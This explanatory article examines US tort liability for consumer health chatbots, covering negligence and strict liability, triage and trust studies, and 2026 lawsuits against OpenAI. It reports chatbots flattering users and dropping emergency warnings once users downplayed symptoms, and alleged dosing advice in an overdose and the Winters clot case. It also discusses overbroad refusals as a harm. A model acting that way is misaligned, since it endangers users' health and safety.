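# Who Pays When a Consumer AI System Gives Harmful Health Advice

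## Chatbots that give health advice and how the law assigns the cost of an injury

A consumer health chatbot is an AI system that gives health advice directly to the public, with no clinician reviewing the answer. It may be a general assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, or a dedicated health product. People describe symptoms to these systems, paste in blood test results and ask whether two medicines are safe together. When someone relies on a wrong answer and is injured, the injury leads to a hospital bill, perhaps months of lost wages and sometimes death, and someone has to bear the cost.

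In the United States, courts decide who bears the cost of an injury mainly under tort law, which covers civil wrongs for which an injured person can claim compensation. Courts developed that law through cases about careless drivers, careless doctors and makers of faulty goods. A chatbot that answers medical questions shares some features with both a doctor and a faulty product. It is still unclear how courts will treat such chatbots, as the legal scholars Etkin and Joralemon (2026) acknowledge in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*.

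### The products and their users

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a separate space inside ChatGPT. Users could connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, then ask about a recent test result or prepare for an appointment. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), more than 260 physicians helped shape the product over two years, and it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". OpenAI first released it to a small group of users. More than 70% of their health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, so the company dropped the separate space. On 23 July it moved the feature into the main chat and began opening it to all US adults, including those on the free plan, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Microsoft also has a health product, Copilot Health.

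AI software in a hospital's record system may flag a dangerous drug combination or suggest a dose, but a physician decides what to do with the suggestion, so a mistake has to get past a trained person before it reaches the patient. A consumer health chatbot's mistakes go straight to the patient. US regulation makes a similar distinction. Jamie Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith who writes for defence lawyers, notes that software supporting a professional's decisions may fall outside the medical-device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while software that guides patients directly has a weaker claim to that exemption.

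Etkin and Joralemon argue that chatbots differ from medical websites because a chatbot tailors its reply to the person's question, tends to agree with the person even when it should not, and invites further questions in a way that makes the advice hard to dislodge later. They also cite an experiment in which lay participants could not reliably tell inaccurate AI answers from those of physicians. They grant, however, that there is force in the objection that patients have read medical websites for decades without anyone needing a new theory of liability.

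The audience is very large. OpenAI put the number of people who bring health questions to ChatGPT at over 230 million a week in January 2026 and over 300 million in July. These are the company's own counts, but outside measurements also point to heavy use. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that US adults had agreed to share, and found that 10.2% were mainly about health, more than for any other subject. Nearly half of the people in the study had at least one conversation that touched on it. (They volunteered, so they may not be typical users.)

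A May 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of US adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, based on a June survey, reports that 34% ever do so. A quarter of all adults told Pew that they use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The last group is probably the most at risk, because a falsely reassuring answer can keep a sick person from seeing a doctor.

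Some people who use AI for health information have few alternatives. In the March poll that KFF cites, 19% of these users said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason they turned to AI, and 18% said the same of not having a regular provider. If a chatbot declines to answer them, they may get no advice at all.

ChatGPT has 300 million weekly health users, so even rare errors are expensive. At a hypothetical rate of one user in a million seriously harmed by a wrong answer each week, there would be 300 injuries a week, or about 15,600 a year.

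### A worked example: verapamil and Paxlovid

In 2023, researchers at Long Island University tested ChatGPT on questions about medicines. They asked whether a patient could take Paxlovid, an antiviral treatment for COVID-19, with verapamil, a blood pressure drug. ChatGPT replied that the combination would cause no ill effects, Deseret News (2023) reported. This was wrong because ritonavir, one of the two drugs in Paxlovid, blocks CYP3A, an enzyme the body uses to clear verapamil. Verapamil then builds up in the blood and can lower blood pressure enough to cause dizziness or fainting.

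Now take a person who is on verapamil, catches COVID-19 and puts the same question to a consumer health chatbot. The chatbot answers that there is no interaction. The person takes both drugs, collapses and needs hospital treatment. Two variants of the story differ in where the Paxlovid came from:

- **Variant A.** It is a leftover pack from someone's earlier illness. No doctor is involved at any point.
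- **Variant B.** A doctor prescribed it without knowing about the verapamil. The patient asked the chatbot before taking the first dose, and its answer settled the matter.

Variant B leaves out the pharmacist, who in practice would have had a chance to catch the problem. The 2023 test is also old for this field, and a current model may well get this question right, but the example requires only that a chatbot get some question of this kind wrong.

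The right answer would have been that patients can take verapamil with Paxlovid, but only with caution, monitoring and possibly a lower dose. That is the advice in the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Paxlovid, the drug's official label, which does not include verapamil among the medicines that patients must not combine with it. The combination still carries a real risk. Verapamil is a calcium channel blocker, a class that ranks second on the label among the medicines most often involved in reported serious reactions with Paxlovid. A 2026 case report, *Profound Synergistic Bradycardia*, describes a slow heartbeat and low blood pressure in a patient who combined Paxlovid with diltiazem, a drug of the same class, though that patient was also taking two other heart drugs.

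So a good answer would have been something like "don't start until a doctor or pharmacist has looked at your verapamil dose". This complicates variant B. The label directs prescribers to review all of a patient's medicines before prescribing Paxlovid, which gives a basis for holding the doctor responsible. But a doctor who had done the review might still have prescribed Paxlovid, with a lower dose of verapamil and instructions to watch for dizziness.

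### What an injured person must prove

Most tort claims over an accidental injury are claims of negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care towards someone to whom the defendant owed it. The stock illustration, which Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* also uses, is a driver who looks at a phone instead of the road and causes a fatal crash. The person suing, the plaintiff, has to establish four things:

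1. **Duty.** The defendant owed the plaintiff some level of care. Drivers owe reasonable care to pedestrians and to other drivers.
2. **Breach.** The defendant fell short of that level, here by looking at the phone.
3. **Causation.** The breach led to the injury. If the pedestrian had stepped out so suddenly that even an attentive driver could not have stopped, the phone made no difference and the claim fails.
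4. **Damage.** The plaintiff suffered a loss that the law recognises, such as a broken leg and the bills that come with it. A driver who texts for an hour and hits nobody has been careless but owes no one compensation.

In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff must show that each of these is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal trial. The level of care required varies with the defendant. The Congressional Research Service notes that doctors owe patients a stricter duty than drivers owe pedestrians, because the law measures doctors against the standard of care prevailing in the medical community.

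Under strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the defendant was careless. The rule applies most prominently to commercial sellers of defective products. Suppose a pressure cooker leaves the factory with a hidden crack in its lid lock, and the lid blows off and burns the cook. The cook must still prove that the cooker was defective and that the defect caused the burns, but if so, the manufacturer has to pay even if its inspections were the best in the industry.

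In the verapamil case, the choice between these two rules could decide the outcome. Suppose the developer, the company that trained the chatbot and offers it to the public, had tested it sensibly on thousands of drug combinations but missed this one. Under negligence, the user would probably lose, because a wrong answer does not prove carelessness. Under strict liability, the developer's diligence would not excuse it, but the user would have to persuade a court that a chatbot is a "product" and that a false statement about verapamil is a defect in it. Much of the dispute over chatbot liability is about who should pay for errors that reasonable care would not have prevented.

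### Who might pay

Under tort law, a user injured by a chatbot's health advice bears the cost unless they prove a claim against someone else. A user who cannot find a lawyer or cannot prove causation still has to pay the hospital bill.

The developer is the obvious target for a claim, but many health apps run on a model that another company trained. A start-up might license a general model, add its own instructions and a drug database, and sell the result under its own name. If that app gets the verapamil question wrong, the fault may lie in the model, the instructions or the database, and each company has a reason to blame the other. A clinician is involved only in variant B, where the patient could sue the prescribing doctor for malpractice, meaning negligence by a professional.

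Insurers often pay the costs of an injury. The patient's health insurer may pay the hospital first, then seek repayment from any money the patient recovers from a defendant. A doctor's malpractice insurer pays claims against the doctor, and a technology company may have its own liability insurance. Insurance spreads the cost over everyone who pays premiums, though a company whose product keeps injuring people can expect its premiums to rise.

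The remaining possibility is a public fund, like the one for injuries from COVID-19 treatments. Under the federal PREP Act, people and companies that supply or administer covered COVID-19 measures are generally immune from suits for money damages, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. In exchange, people who suffer serious injuries directly from the measures may apply to a government compensation programme, as Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 2* explains. The programme has been slow, and Bloomberg Government's *Biden HHS Extends Covid Vaccine Liability Shield Through 2029* reports that about 10,000 of the more than 13,000 COVID-19 claims received by November 2024 were still in review or awaiting review.

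No such fund exists for injuries from chatbot advice. The statute could still matter to the doctor in variant B. ASHE's *Certain PREP Act liability protections for COVID-19 countermeasures extended through 2029* reports that the government has extended the immunity through 2029 for measures that reach patients under a federal agreement. For simplicity, we assume that this prescription was an ordinary commercial one and that the doctor has no immunity.

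### How a civil case proceeds

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what allegedly happened and why the law should give a remedy. Nobody has tested these claims at that point. For instance, EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* reports that a user sued OpenAI in July 2026 over a near-fatal blood clot in the lung, alleging that ChatGPT's advice had delayed care. At this stage, the account of how the advice affected the user's health comes from one side.

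A defendant usually begins by asking the judge to end the case early, through a motion to dismiss in federal court or a demurrer in California state court. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether the defendant would then be legally liable. In variant A, the developer could argue at this stage that it owed no duty to a stranger who asked about a leftover pack of pills. It could not yet argue that the chatbot never gave the answer, or that the user collapsed from COVID-19 itself, because those are disputes about facts, which are resolved later.

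If the judge does not dismiss the case, discovery begins, and each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. This is often the plaintiff's first chance to see how a company tested its system and what it knew about the errors. The defendant can then ask for summary judgment, arguing that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. If the judge denies that request, the case can go to trial and possibly to an appeal. The parties can settle at any point, and most cases that survive the early stages do.

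Surviving a motion to dismiss or a demurrer therefore helps a plaintiff considerably, because it opens the company's files and raises the price of a settlement. It does not establish whether the allegations are true. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit against the company behind the Character.AI chatbots, a federal court in Florida refused in May 2025 to dismiss the case and accepted that a chatbot can count as a product for a claim of defective design. Etkin and Joralemon record that the parties settled in January 2026, before any appeal court had reviewed the ruling. No jury heard the evidence, and judges elsewhere can still disagree with the ruling on the law.

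## How health advice goes wrong, how often, and whether people follow it

The wrong answer about verapamil and Paxlovid was a false statement, but a chatbot can also put someone in hospital without stating anything untrue. Harmful responses come in five kinds, and one answer can belong to several of them:

- **False statement.** The answer contains a factual claim that is wrong, and a user who believes it may get hurt. "These two drugs do not interact" is one.
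- **Omitted warning.** Everything in the answer is true, but it leaves out a danger that the user needed to know about. Suppose the chatbot replies that patients can take verapamil with Paxlovid, and stops there. The user never learns that the verapamil dose may have to come down.
- **Under-triage.** Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. An answer under-triages when it advises less urgent care than the condition needs, such as a doctor's appointment within two days for someone whose asthma attack is getting dangerous.
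- **Agreement with a dangerous plan.** The user proposes something harmful, or insists that a symptom is nothing, and the chatbot goes along with it. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes triage chatbots, built on ChatGPT, Claude and the medical model MedGemma, that correctly recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy. When the simulated user then played the symptom down, without adding any new medical facts, the chatbots dropped the advice and closed the conversation.
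- **Unhelpful refusal.** The chatbot declines, wholly or in part, to give advice that it could have given safely, and the user is worse off. Someone who asks about verapamil at midnight, gets only a line about consulting a professional, and takes the pills anyway has gained nothing by asking.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examined ordinary use by collecting the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An AI model rated the 15,555 health conversations for risk, and one of the researchers read 128 of those rated high-risk. Of those 128, about 48% contained incorrect or harmful advice, including missing warnings. In 44%, ChatGPT failed to send the user to a professional or played down the urgency. In 25%, it endorsed unhealthy behaviour or encouraged the user to rely on it instead of getting help.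 Refusals do not appear in these results, probably because they count as safe on a scale for dangerous advice.

### How often the answers are wrong

Three rates are easy to confuse: how often a chatbot gives a wrong answer, how often someone acts on a wrong answer, and how often someone is injured as a result. Researchers have measured wrong answers many times, but their evidence on what people do with those answers is indirect, and nobody has measured the rate of injury.

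*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, which is the most quoted error rate. The researchers began testing the product two days after its January 2026 launch, when it ran on a version of GPT-5-mini. They wrote 60 patient descriptions and made 16 variants of each, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a friend had said the problem was nothing serious. ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four levels of care, from staying at home to going to the emergency department now. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

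Those 64 responses came from only four descriptions, covering an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Across both sets, the under-triage rate was about 17%. *AI in Health Care*, a client alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, nonetheless uses the larger figure, describing a failure "in over half of emergency scenarios".

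Some of the other results are harder to explain away. ChatGPT Health's banner directing suicidal users to a crisis line appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of suicidal patients. It appeared more reliably for patients who had not thought of a method than for those who had. The product also recommended more care than necessary in 65% of its responses to non-urgent cases, usually a routine appointment.

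Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six early-2026 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same four emergency descriptions. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. It was 21% when the models answered the rewritten cases with a single letter.

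Every free-text "miss" was advice to be seen the same day, which the scorers had to record as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many of these responses also gave conditional advice, such as to go to the emergency department if glucose was above a certain level, but the test ended before the patient could reply. The physician who audited the scoring did not agree that the asthma patient needed the emergency department. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, but their results suggest that 52% is a poor estimate of how often a chatbot would miss an emergency in real use.

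*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers somewhat newer models. Each model gave 150 responses to patients' respiratory questions, and 50 of those responses concerned high-risk cases.

| Model | Under-triage, all responses | Under-triage, high-risk cases | Over-triage, all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% | 5.3% |
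| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% | 7.3% |

For comparison, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of tools that do not use language models, gives under-triage rates from 2% to 17%. The cases and definitions differ too much to rank these tools against language models. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, so even the figures in the table are for older models than those on sale at the end of the year.

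### What changes when real people ask

All of these tests give the model an orderly description of the case, but real users leave things out. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in a randomised trial at Oxford with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read one or two medical scenarios, chose a level of care from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions that might be responsible. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a site such as the National Health Service's.

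When the researchers gave the models the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

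In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out facts the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but they offered 2.2 possibilities on average, only a third of them correct, and users were poor at picking the right one. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

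The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its error rates are out of date, but its finding about the gap between a model alone and a person using it may still hold. Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether better models would help real users or just widen the gap. They also replaced the participants with AI-simulated patients, who did better than the humans and only weakly predicted where humans would fail. This is a reason for caution about tests that rely on simulated users, including *SIM-UT*.

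Roy Chowdhury and Garimella avoided the problem by using real conversations, held between December 2022 and February 2026 with models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Their AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated 21% to 26% of health conversations as high-risk, depending on the country. For questions about symptoms or existing conditions, the range was 33% to 48%. When a user had revealed health details in earlier conversations, the judge rescored the answers with those details included, and about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe no longer did. For example, advice to fast is harmless for most people but can harm a user who has previously mentioned an ulcer.

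In this data, the high-risk rate rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. The researchers suggest that newer models may refuse less and keep people talking longer. The scoring method may also have contributed, because the researchers rated each conversation by its worst message, which would make longer conversations look riskier even if no single answer was worse. An AI model judged which conversations were high-risk, and the researchers had no information about whether anyone was harmed.

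### Whether people act on the advice

The experiment on trust that Etkin and Joralemon cite is *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, by Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Shekar's team took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer them too. Four physicians graded 44% of the AI answers as low in accuracy. Then 96 members of the public rated a mixture of answers without knowing who had written them. On a five-point scale, they gave the low-accuracy AI answers 4.06 for trustworthiness and the doctors' answers 3.85. Their willingness to follow the advice was 3.85 for the low-accuracy AI answers and 3.68 for the doctors'. Neither difference was statistically significant, so people trusted the poor answers about as much as the doctors'.

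The participants were only imagining themselves as patients, and the physicians who graded the answers knew that an AI had written them. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing which were which, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may have been more accurate than the first physicians judged.

*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reviews other experiments, which found that people intended to follow a chatbot's advice less than a physician's. Knowing the source may well make people warier, but wariness does not stop them from acting on the advice. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, describes a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025. Only 4% of recent users strongly trusted AI health information, yet 14%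 said that it had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days.

The evidence on medicines is more limited. Etkin and Joralemon report a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information. Nearly a third of those users, or about 7% of everyone surveyed, had changed their medications because of its answers. *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a Polish survey that recruited through social media, used a narrower measure, which was whether people had changed a health behaviour without first consulting a doctor. Of 880 people who used AI for health, 43% had done so, most often changing their diet, supplements or over-the-counter drugs. They included 56 people, or 6% of the users, who had stopped taking a medicine.

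Chatbots also prompt some people to see a doctor. In a Saudi survey, *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 22.3% had postponed a visit because AI reassured them, while 25.3% had sought care because AI recommended it. In an early 2026 KFF survey, 58% of Americans who reported using AI for physical health advice said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider.

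None of these surveys recorded whether the advice was right, so someone who correctly stayed at home with a cold counts the same as someone who stayed at home with a blood clot.

### Why nobody knows the injury rate

Even documented individual cases can be hard to interpret. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of a 60-year-old man who had read about the dangers of table salt and asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride out of his diet. He replaced sodium chloride with sodium bromide and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT made a false statement or left out a warning, or whether he misunderstood an answer about something else.

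Harm from a chatbot's advice is harder to trace than harm from a doctor's advice or a drug, because doctors record their advice in the patient's chart and drug injuries can be reported to the regulator. As DeVerna and colleagues point out, outside researchers cannot see the chatbot conversation, and a patient who was wrongly reassured may never connect a late diagnosis with it. The company has the conversation but usually not the hospital record. Complaints won't make up for the missing records either, since a user who has just persuaded a chatbot to withdraw an emergency warning is likely to find the new answer helpful.

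Error rates alone can't show how often people are injured. As a hypothetical example, if 10% of answers about drug combinations are wrong, 30% of the people who get a wrong answer act on it, and one in 100 of those people is injured, then three in every 10,000 people who ask are injured. If only one in 10,000 of those who act on a wrong answer is injured, the result is three in a million. The studies so far give a rough estimate of how often answers are wrong, a little evidence of how often people act on them, and none of how often those people are injured.

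### Compared with what

Even if we knew the injury rate, we would need to compare it with the rate for whatever the person would otherwise have done. In variant B of the verapamil case, the patient already had a doctor and could have called the surgery. In variant A, the person might have asked a pharmacist, searched the web, or taken the leftover pills without asking anyone.

The Oxford trial is the most direct evidence on how chatbots compare with web search, and the 2024 chatbots it tested offered no advantage. A fair comparison with doctors is harder to find. In most triage tests, physicians decide the right answer, so the tests do not measure how often an ordinary physician would have got it wrong. Physicians do disagree about the right answer. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked their auditing physician for an independent view on 15 contested responses, that view fell within the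 test's accepted range in only six.

The Oxford trial did not include a group that had to manage without help, which is the most important comparison for people who cannot get care. In the Gallup survey, 32% of recent users in households earning under $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. Among users of all incomes, 46% said they felt more confident talking to a provider, and 22% said AI had helped them identify a problem earlier. These benefits are self-reported, and a person who received false reassurance might report the same confidence.

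Firmer evidence of benefit comes from chatbots built for a single task. *Artificial intelligence–based chatbots to enhance medication adherence* reviews systems that remind and encourage patients to take their medicines. In one of the included studies, pharmacy claims confirmed that chatbot users kept up their statins better than patients receiving usual care. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, tested a chatbot that helps people prepare for an appointment by gathering their history and drafting questions for the clinician. In this trial of 802 US adults, it received higher ratings than a plain chatbot running on the same model, both from participants and from clinicians who did not know which system they were judging. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one is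 better than preparing without one.

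## The lawsuits over health advice from ChatGPT

Nobody knows how many people chatbot advice has injured, partly because outsiders rarely see both the conversation and the medical record. A plaintiff can present both. In 2026, plaintiffs brought at least four suits against OpenAI over deaths or serious injuries that they blame on health advice from ChatGPT. No court has yet tested their evidence.

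### Sam Nelson's overdose

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student in California, died on 31 May 2025 after taking kratom, a plant-based supplement, with alcohol and the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. His parents, Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 12 May 2026. In their complaint, *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*, they say he started using ChatGPT in 2023 for homework and computer problems, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). ChatGPT at first refused to answer his questions about drugs. The parents allege that this changed in 2024 with a newer model, GPT-4o, which helped him choose drugs and suggested increasingly dangerous amounts and combinations.

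Futurism's *Not a Doctor* relays the complaint's account of the last conversation. Nelson had been drinking and had taken a high dose of kratom. He told ChatGPT that he felt sick and asked whether Xanax could help. ChatGPT allegedly replied that mixing kratom and Xanax could be risky, but not that it could kill him. It then gave him dosages, said he could add Benadryl, a sedating antihistamine, and told him to go to a dark, quiet room. According to the complaint, it never told him to get medical help. His mother found him dead the next day.

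Reports of the complaint differ on how much ChatGPT warned him. Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT's Advice Led to Son's Overdose Death* describes a warning that drugs like Xanax could be dangerous with sedatives or opioids, and a remark that Xanax could "smooth out" his high. CBS News reports an allegation that ChatGPT told him it was safe to combine kratom with Xanax. If ChatGPT said that, the statement was false, as in the verapamil case. If it gave a mild warning and then a dose, OpenAI can point to the warning, and the parents can answer that the dose cancelled it out.

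### Scott Winters's blood clots

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor, nearly died on 13 July 2025 of a pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs. His is the suit over a near-fatal clot that EMARKETER reported. The complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Winters v. OpenAI*, quotes many of ChatGPT's messages and alleges that the advice, all from GPT-4o, changed over nine months:

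- **October 2024.** Winters asked why part of his thigh went numb. ChatGPT listed possible reasons, explained when to seek care and advised him to consult a healthcare provider.
- **February and March 2025.** He asked about a prostate test result. ChatGPT interpreted it without sending him to a doctor and offered to help with a treatment plan. In March it gave him a dosing schedule for two supplements.
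- **Early June.** Winters began to have dizzy spells, one of which forced him to break off a sermon. ChatGPT mentioned a neurologist in passing but then analysed the symptoms itself. It told him that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and approved of his staying in a recliner. On 10 June he was too dizzy to stand and asked from the floor how to get back to the chair. ChatGPT explained how to scoot there.
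- **Later in June.** Winters wrote that people in his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital. ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave". It also suggested that his condition would not count as serious until he had had at least eight to ten more episodes.
- **13 July.** Hours before the emergency, he reported tenderness in his groin. ChatGPT called it "not something dangerous". The complaint identifies it as the beginning of the embolism.

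The complaint also alleges that advice to see a professional became rarer as Winters used ChatGPT more, and eventually disappeared. The remaining warning was a small on-screen label telling users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

The medical evidence allows two accounts of how the advice hurt Winters. His hospital doctors concluded that the clots formed because he moved too little, which supports the claim that the advice to stay in the recliner caused them. But the doctors also said that smaller embolisms might have caused his earlier symptoms. If so, he already had clots when ChatGPT endorsed the recliner, and the stronger allegation is under-triage, meaning that ChatGPT explained away the warning signs and he lost weeks in which a doctor might have found the clots. OpenAI can point out that emergency staff examined him on 8 June, after the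 interrupted sermon, and judged him stable.

He eventually told his doctors about the advice. In one note, hospital staff rejected the dysautonomia diagnosis and called it "self-diagnosed from the internet". His occupational therapists recorded that he had received unreliable or incomplete information from ChatGPT. These notes are useful to Winters because hospital staff wrote them a year before he sued, but they do not show what he would have done if ChatGPT had told him to see a doctor.

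### Two suits over changes to medication

The other two suits became public in October. David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old Washington man, alleges that ChatGPT helped him select medications for his mental health problems, told him how much to take and reassured him when he chose to ignore his doctor. He was hospitalized with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.

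On 27 October, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California state court over her death earlier in 2026. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. Tapering means lowering a dose in steps, which doctors also do because stopping these drugs abruptly can cause seizures. The parents have a stronger argument that ChatGPT took over a doctor's role if it was the first to propose coming off the drug. If the woman proposed it, the case may instead be about ChatGPT agreeing with a dangerous plan.

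In both suits, as in variant B of the verapamil case, the person was not relying on a chatbot alone. But while the doctor in variant B may have been careless, the doctors' treatment in these suits may have been right, and ChatGPT allegedly led the patient away from it. If the treatment was right, a malpractice claim against the doctor would fail, and OpenAI would be the only realistic defendant.

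### What the plaintiffs claim and what they want

| Case | Date | Legal claims |
|---|---|---|
| *Turner-Scott* | Filed 12 May 2026 | Defective design; failure to warn; negligence; wrongful death; unfair competition; breach of a California law on AI that implies it has a health licence |
| *Winters* | Filed 22 July 2026 | Strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and for failure to warn; negligence per se; unfair competition; negligent undertaking (against Altman); invasion of privacy |
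| Rosenthal | Reported 16 October 2026 | Include giving medical advice without a licence |
| Parents of the woman with epilepsy | Filed 27 October 2026 | Include practising medicine without a licence |

A design defect is a flaw in a whole product line rather than in one item, so Winters argues that the problem went beyond a few wrong answers. He blames GPT-4o's memory of past conversations, its human-like manner, its tendency to agree with users and its habit of prompting them to continue. He also argues that a safer design was available, because OpenAI's systems already refused some requests for copyrighted material and could have ended conversations during a medical emergency in the same way. The failure-to-warn claims allege that OpenAI did not adequately warn users of dangers it knew or should have known about.

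Negligence per se treats the breach of a safety statute as proof of carelessness. Winters relies on California's long-standing ban on practising medicine without a licence and on a newer law against AI implying that it has a medical licence. *Turner-Scott* also invokes the newer law. According to the Winters complaint itself, that law took effect on 1 January 2026, seven months after Nelson died and more than five months after Winters's embolism. OpenAI can therefore object that it could not have broken the law in 2025.

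The claim against Altman is that he personally took charge of safety work before GPT-4o's release in May 2024 and compressed months of testing into days to beat a competitor. If that claim succeeded, he could owe damages himself. In a more unusual privacy claim, Winters argues that ChatGPT intruded on his mind by using what it had stored about his faith to manipulate his health decisions.

Nelson's parents and Winters both want money and a court order pausing OpenAI's health products. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* says the pause should last until testing and independent oversight show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Winters also asks the court to order OpenAI to destroy GPT-4o, end conversations automatically when someone needs immediate medical help, and build in refusals that users cannot get around for questions about diagnosis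 and treatment.

Refusals that broad could have blocked the October 2024 answer about his numb thigh, which told him when to see a doctor. They would also leave the verapamil user without an answer.

The Winters complaint supports a pause by citing a triage test by Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, in which ChatGPT Health rated more than half of emergencies as less urgent than they were. That figure came from four patient descriptions. The complaint also describes ChatGPT Health as built on GPT-4o's architecture, but it ran on a version of GPT-5-mini when the researchers tested it. The study has some bearing on whether a court should restrict ChatGPT Health, but very little on whether GPT-4o was defective when Winters used it.

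### OpenAI's response

OpenAI called Nelson's death heartbreaking. In a statement quoted by Bloomberg Law, the company said that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, that ChatGPT is "not a substitute for medical or mental health care", and that it has continued to improve responses in sensitive situations. OpenAI did not dispute the parents' account of what ChatGPT told Nelson in that statement. In response to Winters's suit, OpenAI said that its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

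Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* notes that OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, which gives a court less reason to ban the model. The retirement does little to protect OpenAI from a claim for damages, just as a carmaker that stops selling a model with bad brakes can still owe money to the people those brakes injured. The argument against a ban may also not apply in the epilepsy case, because the woman died in 2026 and may have used a newer model.

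Despite the statement that ChatGPT does not replace a doctor, a jury might find it hard to believe that OpenAI did not expect people to ask for advice about their own health. The Winters complaint alleges that OpenAI changed its usage policies on 29 October 2025 to forbid people from using its services for personalised medical advice without a licensed professional. But less than three months later, the company launched a health product that invited users to connect their medical records. The policy change came too late to affect Nelson or Winters, so the plaintiffs may use it mainly as evidence of what OpenAI could have said earlier.

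OpenAI argues in court that ChatGPT is a "software-based service" and not a product, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If OpenAI is right, the plaintiffs cannot use strict product liability and would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

### The coordinated California cases

California allows one judge to handle similar lawsuits from different counties. Each case keeps its own plaintiff and facts, but the judge can manage evidence for all the cases together and rule once on legal questions they share. The proceeding for suits against OpenAI is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431.

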